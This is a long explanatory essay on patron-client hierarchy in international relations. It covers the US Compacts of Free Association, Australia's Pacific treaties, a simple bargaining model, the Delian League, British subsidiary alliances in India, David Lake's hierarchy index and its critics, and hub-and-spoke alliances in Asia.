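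The American veto is probably broader than the Australian ones, although its wording names fewer fields. Micronesia, for example, has "full authority" over its communications, according to its government's text of *The Compact of Free Association*. But if the United States determined that a telecommunications contract was incompatible with its defence role, Micronesia would have to give up the contract. Australia can veto only dealings with outsiders in the fields its treaties list, although both lists are long and Tuvalu's is open-ended.

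Nauru announced a major deal with a Chinese company in August 2025, and Australia learned of it from a press release (Giannini, 2025, *Australia in the dark over Nauru-China development deal*). A patron's veto is of little use if the client does not report its plans, and a patron that wanted to be sure of knowing them would have to put its own officials in the client's ministries. Even a tiny client keeps some power to avoid the veto, because it knows more about its own affairs than its patron does.

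### Who settles disputes, and who can leave

| Treaty | Who decides a dispute | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands Compact | An arbitration board on most subjects; on defence, a joint committee and then the two governments | The United States gives six months' notice; the Marshall Islands must first hold a referendum |
| Falepili Union | The two governments, with no court or third party; either may suspend its obligations meanwhile | Twelve months' notice by either |
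| Nauru–Australia treaty | The two governments, with no court or third party; either may suspend obligations after six months without agreement | Twelve months' notice by either |

The Compact provides for an independent arbitration board with three members. Each government appoints one, and the two governments jointly choose a chairman, or draw one by lot if they cannot agree. The board can make binding decisions on disputes over matters such as grants or migration, but it has no jurisdiction over the defence title, so the United States decides what its own defence veto covers.

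The two countries' rights to end the Compact are less equal than they look. If Marshallese voters had ended the whole Compact in its first twenty years, the defence title would have stayed in force until the twentieth anniversary, but the right to live in the United States would not have. If the defence title ends, the Marshall Islands must still refrain from actions that the United States finds incompatible with its defence role. The United States would still respond to an attack on the islands as long as a separate security agreement lasted.

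The Marshall Islands and Micronesia tried to loosen these controls when they renegotiated in the early 2000s. Washington refused and added the clauses that made its veto permanent, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of American military commitments abroad. Micronesia's chief negotiator, Peter Christian, told Congress in 2002 that several American demands were inconsistent with his country's sovereignty. Palau's strategic denial clause can end only if Palau and the United States both agree.

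The grants expire after a fixed term, while the defence terms continue indefinitely. Every twenty years or so, the islands must therefore ask for new money from a government that already has the defence terms it wanted.

### The same bargain in a second period

A promise creates a commitment problem when both sides want it now but one side will later gain by breaking it. In the one-period example, the client valued security at 3 per unit and autonomy at 1, and the guarantee added 2 units of security. Suppose this client starts with 8 units of autonomy and an army that provides another 2 units of security, and gives up 2 units of autonomy for the guarantee. Over the years, the patron's troops take over the army's work, and the client disbands its army to save money. The client still has 4 units of security, but all of them now come from the patron.

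The patron then threatens to leave unless the client gives up more. Without protection, the client would lose all 4 units of security, worth 4 × 3 = 12 to it, while all the autonomy it began with is worth only 8. The patron can therefore demand all 8 units of autonomy, and the client will agree.

| Outcome for the client | Value of security | Value of autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never signs and keeps its army | 6 | 8 | 14 |
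| The original terms hold | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| It disbands its army and the patron leaves | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| It disbands its army and the patron takes everything | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The client ends up with 12, less than the 14 it would have had if it had never signed. The patron's threat is believable because the original alliance was worth only 1 to the patron, while the client would lose 10 if the alliance ended.

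A client that foresees all this may sign anyway. If the figures are yearly, it gains 4 a year compared with staying alone while the original terms last, and loses 2 a year afterwards. The alliance leaves it worse off overall only if the years after the terms change outnumber the years before by more than two to one. A ruler with an enemy army at the border, or one who expects to die before the terms change, could reasonably accept the later losses.

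If the client cares only about the long run, it should sign when it thinks the patron is more than one-third likely to keep its word. At exactly one-third, signing and refusing are worth the same (18 × ⅓ + 12 × ⅔ = 14). Below that, the client should refuse, and the patron loses its gain too. The patron therefore has reason to find a way to bind itself in advance.

The example leaves out the money the client saves by having no army, which would make the bad outcome less bad. It also assumes the client can never rebuild its army. The argument applies to anything a client lets decline because its patron supplies it, which could include a country's own AI developers as well as its soldiers.

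### The Delian League

In 478 BC, after the Greeks had driven back a Persian invasion, many cities on the islands and coasts of the Aegean asked Athens to lead a league against Persia. Each city contributed either warships or money. Athenian treasurers kept the money on the sacred island of Delos, where a council of the allies met. The Athenian historian Thucydides puts the first yearly total at 460 talents and describes the allies as independent at the start.

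Most of Athens's allies soon grew tired of campaigning and sent money instead of ships, and Athens used the money to enlarge its own fleet. When the allies later revolted, they had neither the ships nor the experience to fight, and Thucydides blames them for this.

Naxos tried to leave the Delian League in about 470 BC, and the Athenians besieged it and forced it back in. Thasos revolted a few years later over a mine and trading posts on the mainland. It held out for more than two years, then lost the mine, its fleet and its city walls. In about 454 BC the Athenians moved the league's treasury to Athens. The fighting with Persia largely stopped within a few years, but Athens kept collecting the allies' payments, and in 425 BC it raised the assessment to roughly three times the original figure. Athens also required allied cities to send serious criminal cases to Athenian courts.

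As in the two-period example, the league's allies had stopped maintaining their own forces before the terms got worse. But the patron in the example threatens only to leave, whereas Athens attacked cities that tried to leave the league. The allies' lack of ships exposed them to both abandonment and attack. After the war with Persia had wound down, they probably obeyed more from fear of Athens than from fear of being left alone.

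### Subsidiary alliances in India

From the late eighteenth century, the East India Company, the British trading company that came to rule much of India, used a standard form of treaty with Indian rulers. The Company stationed troops under British officers in the ruler's territory and promised to defend him. The ruler paid for the troops, gave up independent diplomacy and dismissed other Europeans from his service. A British official called the Resident lived at his court. Historians call these arrangements subsidiary alliances, after the subsidy the ruler paid.

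The Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a large state in central India, had good reason to want protection. In 1795 the Marathas, his powerful neighbours, defeated him at Kharda after the British had declined to help. He expanded a corps of about 14,000 men under French officers, which gave him an army and a link with France, Britain's main rival. In 1798 he signed a treaty with the East India Company that disbanded the corps and replaced it with British-led battalions at his expense. Two years later, he ceded territory to fund their pay permanently. In 1853 the Company took over the administration of Berar, a rich cotton-growing province, to cover the debts for another force that the British had organized in his name.

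Hyderabad kept its ruler and its internal government for 150 years but lost its equal standing with the British. When a later Nizam asked in the 1920s for the return of Berar, the viceroy, Lord Reading, replied that no Indian ruler could claim to negotiate with the British government as an equal.

Awadh, in northern India, lost far more. Its ruler came to terms with the Company in 1765 after losing a war to it, so the relationship was less voluntary. Awadh's yearly payment to the Company rose from 5 million rupees in 1787 to 7.6 million in 1798. In 1801 the governor-general, Lord Wellesley, imposed a treaty that made the ruler give up about half his territory in place of the payment and disband most of his army. The treaty guaranteed him the other half, but obliged him to govern it well and follow the Company's advice.

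In 1856 the Company annexed that half as well, saying the king had governed badly. He had few troops left to resist with, and he refused to sign a treaty handing over his kingdom. Thomas Munro, a Company administrator, had warned in 1817 that subsidiary forces tended to make Indian governments weak and oppressive, because a ruler had less need to please his subjects when foreign troops protected him from them. If Munro was right, British protection helped cause the misrule that the British later used to justify annexing Awadh.

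These cases show how protection can turn into domination. They are weak evidence of how often it does, since historians remember Athens and the East India Company because they built empires.

### Keeping some arms

In the example, a client that keeps its whole army would lose only 2 units of security if the patron left. Those units are worth 6, so the patron can demand at most 6 units of autonomy, which would leave the client with 14, the same as without an alliance. If the client keeps only half its army, it would lose 3 units of security, worth 9. That is more than all its autonomy is worth, so the patron could still demand all of it. With these figures, a client must keep at least two-thirds of its army before the patron's maximum demand starts to fall.

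The Delian League gives some support to this. When Athens and Sparta went to war in 431 BC, Chios and Lesbos were the only league members still supplying ships, and they had kept the most independence. Thucydides has envoys from Mytilene, the main city on Lesbos, say that Athens had spared them partly because it feared their navy, and that equal fear was the only secure basis for an alliance. The envoys were asking Sparta for help, so they had reason to exaggerate Athenian malice. Mytilene revolted in 428 BC, but its fleet was not strong enough to win, and Athens took its ships and pulled down its walls.

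This remedy is not available to Tuvalu or Palau. No army they could afford would make much difference against a large state, so they lose little by not having one.

### A rival patron

Suppose a rival would supply all 4 units of security for 4 units of autonomy. The first patron could then demand no more than 4, even if the client had no army. A credible rival thus protects a disarmed client better than half an army would. This may be why treaties of protection so often exclude other powers. The Nizam dismissed his French officers, and the Compacts keep foreign forces out of the islands. Australia's vetoes cover banking and telecommunications as well as defence, which would make it hard for a rival to gain a foothold through commerce.

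Help from a rival power can also come too late or not at all. Thasos appealed to Sparta during its revolt, and according to Thucydides the Spartans secretly agreed to invade Athenian territory, but an earthquake and a revolt of their own serfs kept them at home. They sent a fleet to Mytilene, but it reached the area after the city had surrendered.

The Compacts are a better test, because the same clients negotiated with the same patron under different conditions. In the early 2000s, when China was much less active in the Pacific, the islands failed to loosen American control. In 2023 they negotiated amid what the Congressional Research Service calls "increasing strategic competition" with China. The Marshall Islands got about $1 billion in grants and trust fund contributions for 2004–23 and about $2.3 billion for 2024–43. Micronesia's total rose from about $2.1 billion to $3.3 billion. The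 real improvement was smaller, because these figures are not adjusted for inflation and part of the Marshallese increase is a $700 million trust fund that also covers the effects of nuclear testing.

The defence terms did not change. Competition with China seems to have increased what the United States paid the islands without restoring any of their autonomy. China could not simply replace the United States in the near term, but Washington had reason to worry about what unhappy voters might do in a referendum. This explanation is plausible, though another administration might have paid more even without a rival in the region.

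### A right to leave

An exit clause helps the client only if it can find another patron or rebuild its forces during the notice period. In the example, the client with no army loses 10 by leaving, even if the treaty permits it. Twelve months might be long enough to find another patron, but not to raise an army.

The patron can also use the termination clause. An American notice to end the Marshallese Compact could take effect in six months, and tens of thousands of families have arranged their lives around the right to work in the United States. This gives Washington leverage even if it never threatens to leave. A client has some protection when its patron wants something specific from its territory. The United States has base rights on the Marshallese atoll of Kwajalein, where it tests missile defences, until 2066, with an option for another twenty years. However, those rights rest on a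 separate agreement that would outlast the Compact, so the islands could not easily threaten to withdraw them.

Tuvalu and Nauru have a less drastic option than leaving their treaties, because they can suspend their obligations during a dispute. A Tuvaluan government could suspend the Australian veto by giving written notice. Australia could suspend its duties in the same way, so a government would have to consider whether it could do without Australian help in the meantime. It might well decide that it could if the quarrel were over one contract.

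### Shared institutions and self-restraint

John Ikenberry, the political scientist who reviewed Lake's book, thinks that a patron can bind itself. In *After Victory* (2001), he argues that a state that has just won a great war has reason to limit its power because its lead will not last. If it accepts rules and joint institutions while it is strong, weaker states resist its leadership less, and the rules may still favour it after it has declined. The weaker states accept this arrangement because the institutions reduce their fear of being dominated or abandoned.

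Ikenberry argues that the United States bound itself to its commitments after 1945 through NATO and the new economic organizations. He says American democracy helped because allied governments could see how Washington made its decisions and lobby the people who made them. A promise is also more believable when undoing it takes years of public debate than when a single ruler can reverse it quickly.

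In the two-period example, the patron gains 1 a year on the original terms and 8 − 1 = 7 if it takes all the client's autonomy. It therefore gives up 6 a year by keeping its word, and it will do so only if breaking its word would lose it at least that much in some other way. The most obvious loss is Lake's governance costs, since the patron may need troops to control a client that has no autonomy left. Other allies may also become harder to recruit.

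The British learned about these consequences in Awadh, which they annexed in 1856. The next year it became one of the main centres of the great revolt against the Company. When the Crown took over the government of India in 1858, Queen Victoria's proclamation said that Britain wanted no more territory in India and would honour the Company's treaties with Indian princes. Hundreds of princely states then survived until independence. Britain restrained itself only after a very damaging revolt, and no institution let the princes outvote it.

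The Delian League is a hard case for Ikenberry's argument, because it had both a council of allies and a democratic patron. In Thucydides, envoys from Mytilene say that votes were divided among too many allies for them to unite against Athens. The Athenian assembly was open enough to reverse itself. After Mytilene revolted, it ordered the execution of every adult man in the city, then reopened the debate the next day and sent a ship to cancel the order. But the speaker who won the second debate argued that mercy served Athens' interests, and the Athenians still executed the leaders of the revolt, more than a thousand men according to Thucydides.

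NATO fits Ikenberry's argument much better. When France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told American forces to leave, they did, whereas Athens besieged Naxos for trying to leave the Delian League. But American leaders also had to consider the Soviet Union, and attacking France would have frightened every other ally. For most of the period Ikenberry relies on, the United States had both institutions and a rival, so it is hard to tell which restrained it. He answers that its alliances survived the Soviet collapse. This is a fair point, but their survival shows that the allies wanted to stay, not that institutions could have stopped Washington from demanding more.

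### The patron's own courts and legislature

A client state usually cannot take its patron to an international court, but it can sometimes use the patron's domestic courts. The original Compact with Palau pledged the "full faith and credit" of the United States for the promised payments and let Palau enforce them in the United States Claims Court. This is a strong commitment because American governments generally obey American judges. The 2003 text of the Compact with the Marshall Islands is weaker because the pledge depends on the country's compliance with the terms of the aid, and the United States may withhold money for a breach.

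A client can bargain away its access to the courts, too. Marshall Islanders were suing the United States over the nuclear tests when the first Compact took effect. The Compact set up a $150 million compensation fund as a "full and final settlement", which ended the lawsuits. In 2004 the American government concluded that it had no legal basis for considering further compensation. The Marshallese government claims roughly $3 billion in unpaid damages, which it pursued in the 2023 negotiations because it could no longer do so in court.

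Judges can enforce only what the legislature has enacted. The United States and Palau agreed on fifteen years of new aid in 2010, but Congress did not fund the agreement in full until the 2018 budget. Palau received annual aid in the meantime but had no enforceable right to the rest. The economic terms for Micronesia and the Marshall Islands expired in September 2023, and Congress did not approve new ones until March 2024, having earlier dropped them from a defence bill because of disagreements over spending. Three temporary budget laws covered part of the gap. The United States kept control of the islands' defence throughout both delays.

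Legislators can also press an executive that neglects its promises. In January 2026 the House Subcommittee on Indian and Insular Affairs announced an oversight hearing on how the government was carrying out the new terms (*Implementation of the Compact of Free Association Amendments Act of 2024*, 2026). Four months later, the GAO reported that implementation and oversight were still behind schedule. This attention is useful to the islands, but it depends on American legislators staying interested in three countries whose citizens cannot vote in congressional elections.

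British history gives less reason for confidence. In 1784 Parliament declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation". Seventeen years later, Wellesley nevertheless forced Awadh to cede half its territory. The Company's directors had him recalled in 1805, largely because his wars cost so much, but they did not give the land back. After the Company annexed Awadh in 1856, the king's mother travelled to London to appeal to the Queen and Parliament, without success.

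In the Indian Independence Act of 1947, Parliament also cancelled Britain's treaties with the princely states, including the one that promised to defend Hyderabad. The Nizam wanted to remain independent of India. In September 1948 Indian troops invaded, and his army surrendered within five days.

In December 2023, the United States Congress passed a law that bars a president from taking the country out of NATO unless two-thirds of the Senate consents or Congress passes an act allowing it. The law would make formal withdrawal difficult, but it cannot make an unwilling president send troops to defend an ally.

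## How hierarchy is measured and what client states gain

The Marshall Islands' Compact contains an explicit defence veto, but the treaties that tie Germany, Japan and Canada to the United States have no such clause, so scholars need indirect signs to judge which of the three is most subordinate. David Lake used four such signs to score countries' subordination to the United States for each year from 1950 to 2000. With these scores he could examine whether client states get anything for the autonomy they give up.

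### Troops, allies, currency and trade

One of Lake's two security indicators is the number of American troops in a country divided by its population. Troops in a client state can draw it into the patron's wars, but they can also keep it from starting its own. Lake notes that American soldiers near the North Korean border stood in the way of any attack by South Korea.

The other security indicator is the number of a country's outside allies, those not also allied with the United States. Lake takes them as a sign that the country has an alternative to the United States. He counts them, adds 1, and divides 1 by the total. A U.S. ally with no outside allies therefore scores 1, a U.S. ally with one scores ½, and a U.S. ally with three scores ¼. A country not allied with the United States scores 0.

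For the economy, Lake ranks exchange-rate regimes on a four-level scale. Currencies that float freely rank lowest, followed by those that move against the dollar in small planned steps, and then those with a fixed dollar rate. Countries rank highest if they use the dollar itself or have a currency board, which may issue only as much money as it can back with dollars. The higher a country ranks, the more its interest rates depend on American decisions.

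The remaining indicator is relative trade dependence. Lake takes a country's trade with the United States as a share of its GDP and subtracts the combined share for Britain, France, Russia and China, the other permanent members of the UN Security Council. If trade with the United States equals 40 per cent of GDP and trade with the other four equals 15 per cent, the figure is 25 per cent. Lake records negative figures as zero.

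To make the indicators comparable, he divides each by its highest value for any country in 1995. He then adds the two security indicators and rescales the sum so that the highest total for 1995 is 1, and he does the same for the two economic indicators. Panama had the highest security score that year and Canada the highest economic score.

### Working out Germany's score

In 1999 the United States had about 65,000 troops in Germany, a country of 82 million people, or 0.8 for every thousand inhabitants. In 1995 it had roughly 8,000 troops in Panama, a country of 2.7 million, or 3.0 per thousand. Germany had no allies outside NATO.

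| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Troops, compared with Panama in 1995 | 0.8 ÷ 3.0 | 0.27 |
| Outside allies | 1 ÷ (0 + 1) | 1.00 |
| Sum | 0.27 + 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Security score (Panama's sum in 1995 was 2) | 1.27 ÷ 2 | 0.635 |

Kurz's dissertation *Shared Norms, Hierarchical Maintenance, and International Hierarchy* (2013), which builds on Lake's data, gives Germany the highest score on its list for 1999, at 0.636. Japan is second at 0.554 and Britain third at 0.534.

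Germany's score comes mostly from its lack of outside allies, and many other countries' scores come almost entirely from the same source. Canada, Haiti and Paraguay all score between 0.500 and 0.502, although they have very different relations with Washington. Panama's score fell from 1 to 0.501 in four years because American troops were leaving under the canal treaties. In practice, the index mostly separates countries whose only allies are the United States and its friends from everyone else. It captures finer differences only where American troops are numerous.

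The index also misses some obvious clients. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel score zero on alliances because they have no formal alliance treaty with the United States, a flaw Lake acknowledges. South Korea, whose army an American general would command in a war, is not among the top 25 countries on Kurz's list. Paraguay made the list with hardly any American troops, so South Korea must have had either a low alliance score or missing data. Even a correct score would leave out American wartime command, which none of Lake's indicators covers.

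Some of the economic scores are odder. Malaysia ranks third on Kurz's list for 1999, behind Canada and Panama. In 1998, its government had fixed the currency to the dollar and imposed capital controls, against the International Monetary Fund's usual advice. By Lake's measure, Malaysia had given the United States some control over its monetary policy, although its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, thought he was taking control back from foreign investors.

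Kurz also compared both scores with votes in the UN General Assembly that the State Department had identified as important to the United States. If the scores measure authority, high-scoring countries should vote with Washington more often. The correlation was weak for the security score (0.30) and in the wrong direction for the economic score (−0.12). UN votes are a poor test of obedience, since many are symbolic, but they at least record something Washington asked governments to do.

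Shea (2025), in *Measuring Hierarchy*, replaces Lake's fixed formula with a statistical model. The model treats hierarchy as not directly observable and estimates it from many signs, including foreign aid as well as trade, alliances and troops. This improves on adding two numbers because the model can estimate how much weight each sign deserves and how uncertain each country's score is, but it cannot show whether the host country wants the troops.

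### Client states spend less on defence

Lake's best-known result, reported in *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007), is that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less of their GDP on defence. He used a linear regression on yearly country data from 1950 to 2000 to estimate how defence spending varies with hierarchy when other conditions are the same.

*Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online course notes, reruns the test on Lake's data with a model better suited to spending figures, which are mostly small with a few very large ones. The chapter controls for a country's involvement in a militarized dispute, number of other alliances, income per person, level of democracy, and military capabilities. A one-point rise in the security score lowers the logarithm of defence spending as a share of GDP by 1.46. If there were no relationship, an estimate this large would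 occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

A full point is the gap between a country with no hierarchy and Panama in 1995, which is an extreme comparison. Half a point is the gap between a country outside the American system and an ally like Canada. According to the chapter's estimate, a half-point increase multiplies spending by e^(−0.73), or 0.48, so the ally spends about half as much as an otherwise similar outsider. If the ally spends 2 per cent of GDP, it would have to spend about 4.2 per cent on its own. That is a very large saving, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.5 to 6.8 per cent around the 4.2 per cent figure.

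The economic score has no clear relationship with defence spending in either Lake's analysis or the rerun. Lake suggests that he may have measured economic hierarchy badly, or that economic subordination does not bring military protection. If the second is right, the finding supports his theory, because client states save on defence only where they have traded autonomy for security.

However, Lake reports in a footnote to his 2009 article that the effects of hierarchy usually stop being statistically significant when he adds variables for a country's region. This suggests that his result comes mostly from differences between regions. Countries in the Americas have high hierarchy scores and small armies, while countries in the Middle East have low scores and large armies. Within a region, the more subordinate countries do not clearly spend less on defense.

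Lake replies that the effects of region and hierarchy are hard to separate because hierarchies cluster by region. A patron that has already paid for ships and bases to protect one client state can protect the neighbours for little more, so it can ask them to give up less autonomy in return. The neighbours also benefit if the patron keeps the first client from attacking them. This explains the clustering well, but it leaves open whether Uruguay, for example, spends little on defence because the United States protects it or because nobody is likely to invade it.

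### Trade, rescue and war

Lake reports that client states are also more open to trade, especially with other clients of the same patron. He also reports that patrons are more likely to help their clients in a crisis, and that clients in return are more likely to join their patron's wars. The files on Lake's *Data* page show that he analysed individual crises, pairs of countries and wartime coalitions as well as yearly figures for each country. The footnote about regions applies to these results too.

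Client states join their patron's wars partly in return for protection. Lake observes that they often had no immediate interest in these wars and contributed little or nothing to the fighting, so he interprets their declarations of war as a show of respect for the patron's authority. Nearly every Latin American state joined the Allies in the Second World War, for instance, but only Brazil and Mexico sent forces to fight overseas. Several of the others declared war only in early 1945, when doing so was required for a seat at the conference that founded the United Nations, which gave them a good reason to join besides any respect for American authority.

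The pattern also has large exceptions. Canada and Germany, the highest scorer on Kurz's list, refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory. All three countries were among the 25 most subordinate in 1999.

Client states may also gain peace with one another. *Rules and Enforcement* finds that countries with higher security scores start fewer militarized disputes. By its estimates, a half-point rise in the score would cut a country's yearly chance of starting one from about 8 per cent to about 5 per cent. In a 2009 article, Lake compares eight regions around 2000 and finds that those where the United States has more authority tend to be more peaceful. He contrasts Argentina and Brazil, which learned to manage their rivalry under American dominance, with India and Pakistan, which did not. His main exception is ASEAN,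 the association of South-East Asian states, which developed its own ways of keeping the peace mostly after American forces had left Vietnam. Eight regions are too few to rule out other explanations, such as the spread of democracy in Europe.

Kyle Beardsley and colleagues, in *Hierarchy and the Provision of Order in International Politics* (2020), used the arms trade to measure hierarchy, rather than troops and treaties. A country that has bought its tanks and aircraft from one supplier cannot quickly switch to another, because it depends on the first for spare parts, ammunition and training. They found less conflict among states in the same arms-trading community, mainly where a strong state dominated it. This is consistent with Lake's view that hierarchy can reduce conflict, but it does not require weaker states to accept the strong state's right to command, since the fear of losing spare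 parts could be enough to restrain them.

### Protection without authority

A protected state has reason to spend less on defence whether or not it obeys its protector. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued that when a large ally deters a common enemy, the small allies are safer too and can leave most of the spending to the large one. This free-riding explanation predicts the same low spending as Lake's theory.

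The two explanations differ over what the small state gives in return for protection. A free rider gives nothing, while Lake's client state gives up some autonomy. Johnson's finding that the states most in need of an ally promised the most is better evidence on this point than any regression on defence budgets, because it would be surprising if states got protection for nothing. But this finding does not establish authority either, since a frightened government may concede something in a treaty without accepting any general duty to obey.

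Another objection to Lake's result is that the United States sends troops where it expects wars. His scores for East Asia peaked during the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Countries in danger also spend heavily on their own forces, as South Korea does, so the placement of troops would make him underestimate how much the American presence saves them. The alliance half of the index probably creates the opposite error, because many of the countries without outside allies are in the Americas, where the danger of invasion is low. Since the alliance half makes up most of a typical ally's score, Lake has probably overestimated the saving on balance.

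Bases can also result from coercion. Panama had the highest security score in 1995, and Germany and Japan had the highest in 1999. The United States had invaded Panama in 1989, partly from bases already there, and had occupied Germany and Japan after defeating them in the Second World War. Kurz's model, which predicted countries' scores from the values they shared with the United States, gave scores for Germany and Japan that were much too low. He attributes the errors to the war and the occupations, which the model left out.

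Lake could answer that German and Japanese voters have had decades of free elections in which to remove American forces and have not done so. This is a fair answer for those two countries, but it works less well for Panama, which took back the American bases once the treaties allowed it. A plain count of troops would even include those at Guantánamo Bay, which Cuba's government has wanted the United States to leave for more than sixty years.

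Kurz does offer some evidence for legitimacy. Countries with more Christians and more capitalist economies had higher scores, as one would expect if governments more readily accept the leadership of a country like their own. During the Cold War, an entirely Christian population was associated with a security score more than 0.3 higher than a population with no Christians. But Latin America is overwhelmingly Christian, and nearly all of it belonged to the same American-led pact, so this could be another effect of region.

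His evidence on obedience is less favourable to Lake. He tested whether American sanctions, military interventions and aid were associated with greater compliance by other states between 1950 and 2010, and found that they seldom were. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) addresses the similar puzzle of why countries that receive more conditional military aid tend to cooperate less on security. The donor may pay most to the governments least willing to help, so the correlation does not show that aid backfires. It does suggest that many recipients bargain over each request, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to comply.

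### Authority through networks

Paul MacDonald, an American political scientist, debated the role of hierarchy with Lake in the journal *International Security* in 2008. In *Embedded authority* (2017), he agrees with Lake that hierarchy means authority and not just inequality, but he thinks this authority depends more on informal practices and subtle manipulation than on rules or formal procedures. The patron shares power with intermediaries in the weaker state, and its position among them determines how much it can do.

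MacDonald calls such positions access, brokerage and yoking. Roughly, a patron has access if it can reach influential people inside the client state. It is a broker if people who need each other can deal only through it, and it yokes groups when it joins parties that had no connection before. Lake's bargain is between a patron and a population, but in MacDonald's account a patron may gain control because local groups cannot combine without it, even if the population as a whole never agreed to anything.

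MacDonald draws on British India, which fits this description well. The East India Company had few British officials, so it relied on Indian bankers for credit, Indian agents and interpreters for business, and Indian recruits for most of its army. A ruler who wanted to resist faced many subjects who profited from the British connection. MacDonald also points out that Lake, in an earlier book, thought negotiating a hierarchy voluntarily might be almost too burdensome for the patron, and had to explain some cases by coercion by technologically superior states.

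If MacDonald is right, Lake's index leaves out much of what gives a patron control. Two countries might host the same number of American troops per person and get the same security score, even if only one has generals who trained in the United States and banks that depend on American credit. Nobody has a complete list of such ties for every country, so MacDonald's theory is much harder to test than Lake's. A historian can usually find some network behind a successful patron, but testing the theory also requires looking for similar networks where the patron failed.

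### When the patron prefers a weaker ally

Allies' low defence spending may also suit the patron. The political scientist Brian Blankenship makes this argument in *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, a summary of his book in The National Interest. A patron would like its allies to pay more for the common defence, but an ally that can defend itself needs the patron less and may act independently. The patron must therefore choose between saving money and keeping control. Blankenship concludes that the United States has often deliberately accepted free-riding.

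This matches the earlier example of the client that disbanded its army. Lake treats low spending as a benefit that client states receive for their autonomy, but on Blankenship's account it also helps keep them from getting that autonomy back.

The theory predicts that a patron will press medium-sized allies hardest to contribute, because they can help but cannot manage alone. The smallest allies have little to contribute, and the largest, which could contribute most, could also leave the alliance if they built up their forces. The patron should press all its allies harder when the common enemy is dangerous or the patron's own resources are short. Pressure works when the patron can credibly threaten to leave and the ally fears being abandoned.

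### Allied spending since 2025

Allies of the United States have recently promised to spend much more on defence. At the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025, members set a target of 5 per cent of GDP for defence and related spending by 2035, with at least 3.5 per cent for core military needs. Later that year, South Korea promised to reach 3.5 per cent, and Japan moved its 2 per cent target forward by two years. President Trump had pressed allies to spend more and repeatedly questioned whether the United States should defend those that did not pay enough.

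All of the rival theories can explain the increase, so these promises are a poor test of them. In Lake's theory, a client state that expects less protection should spend more on its own defence, and so should a free rider. The allies may also have spent more because their patron told them to, in which case obedience raises defence spending instead of lowering it. Lake's correlation covers a period when Washington often complained about low allied spending but tolerated it, and it might not hold for a patron that insists on more.

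Fear of Russia explains the differences in allies' defence spending better than obedience to Washington does. NATO estimates that Poland spent about 4.5 per cent of GDP on defence in 2025 and Spain about 2 per cent, and Spain's government refused to accept the 3.5 per cent target. Both countries have the same patron and faced the same demand, but Poland borders Russian territory and Spain is at the other end of Europe.

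Blankenship's theory implies that American pressure should work best on frightened allies, and it did. It is less clear why Washington set the same target for Germany, which has more potential than any other European ally to do without American protection. Perhaps competition with China has strained American resources so much that saving money now matters more than control. The theory allows for that, but it would be more convincing if it predicted when saving money would start to outweigh control. Alternatively, the Trump administration may value control over European defence less than earlier governments did.

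The allies have reasons to spend the money in ways that reduce their dependence. *With or without you* attributes this concern about dependence to junior allies generally, and ordinary citizens seem to share it. When Leppo surveyed South Koreans about alliance partners of varying reliability, respondents trusted the agreement less and wanted less military integration if the partner was unreliable.

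The weapons a government buys may therefore reveal more about its autonomy than the amount it spends. In May 2025 the European Union set up SAFE, a €150 billion loan programme for weapons. Under its rules, components from countries other than EU members and a few partners may generally make up no more than 35 per cent of a product's cost. Governments that follow this rule will depend less on American suppliers, whatever share of GDP they spend on defence. Poland, which has bought many of its new weapons from the United States and South Korea, may come to have one of the largest armies in Europe and still need American spare parts for its aircraft.

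## Hub-and-spoke alliances in Asia

In the early Cold War, the American allies in East Asia lacked the shared institutions that let European governments agree on joint rules for buying weapons. The United States signed separate security treaties with Japan in 1951, South Korea in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954, and the three were not allied with one another. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953, called them "spokes on a wheel". Scholars now call this a hub-and-spoke system, with the United States as the hub.

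In Europe, the United States joined eleven other countries in a single alliance, NATO, in 1949. Scholars disagree about whether the United States wanted a different system in Asia or merely ended up with one.

### The powerplay argument

Victor Cha, who worked on Asia for the US National Security Council in the 2000s, thinks Washington chose separate alliances in order to control its allies. In *Powerplay*, Cha (2010) uses the title word to mean building an unequal alliance designed to give the patron as much control as possible over the smaller ally's actions.

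Cha's argument in *Powerplay*, a 2016 Carnegie Council talk, begins with two dangerous U.S. allies. Syngman Rhee, the president of South Korea, talked openly of marching north to unify Korea by force. Chiang Kai-shek, whose Nationalist government had fled to Taiwan after losing China's civil war in 1949, wanted to retake the mainland. He kept troops on islands just off the Chinese coast and paid guerrillas in Burma to raid China. Both men ruled harshly and had doubtful legitimacy at home, which gave them a political reason to start a war. According to Cha, Eisenhower worried that Chiang wanted to pull the United States into a nuclear war with China.

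A great power would normally keep its distance from allies who might start a war. But after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American officials came to believe in the domino theory, which held that the fall of one small country to communism could bring down its neighbours. If they were right, the United States would have to rescue Rhee or Chiang even if he had started the war himself. If it had kept its distance, it would have lost its influence over their decisions and still had to fight in their wars.

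Cha argues that Truman and Eisenhower therefore moved closer to both men. They promised protection, supplied military and economic aid, and used the resulting dependence to restrain the two leaders. Eisenhower, for example, refused to approve a shipment of aircraft until Chiang promised to stop funding the guerrillas in Burma.

The last step explains why the alliances were separate. In a joint alliance, Washington would have had to persuade several allies at once, and they could have supported one another. *Doubling Down on Asia*, a review from the American think tank FPRI, notes that Rhee and Chiang tried to combine their efforts and that Washington worked to prevent it. In his book, also called *Powerplay* (2016), Cha concludes that small states can best restrain a great power through joint institutions, while a great power can best restrain small states by dealing with each separately.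 Cha's account therefore differs from Ikenberry's, in which a patron joins institutions to reassure weaker states rather than avoiding them to keep control over them.

### Command of South Korea's army

South Korean President Syngman Rhee had handed over command of his troops in 1950, and the United States kept it after the armistice of July 1953 so that he could not attack the North on his own. The alliance treaty, signed that October, obliged the United States to help only if South Korea was attacked, so Rhee could not count on support for a war he started.

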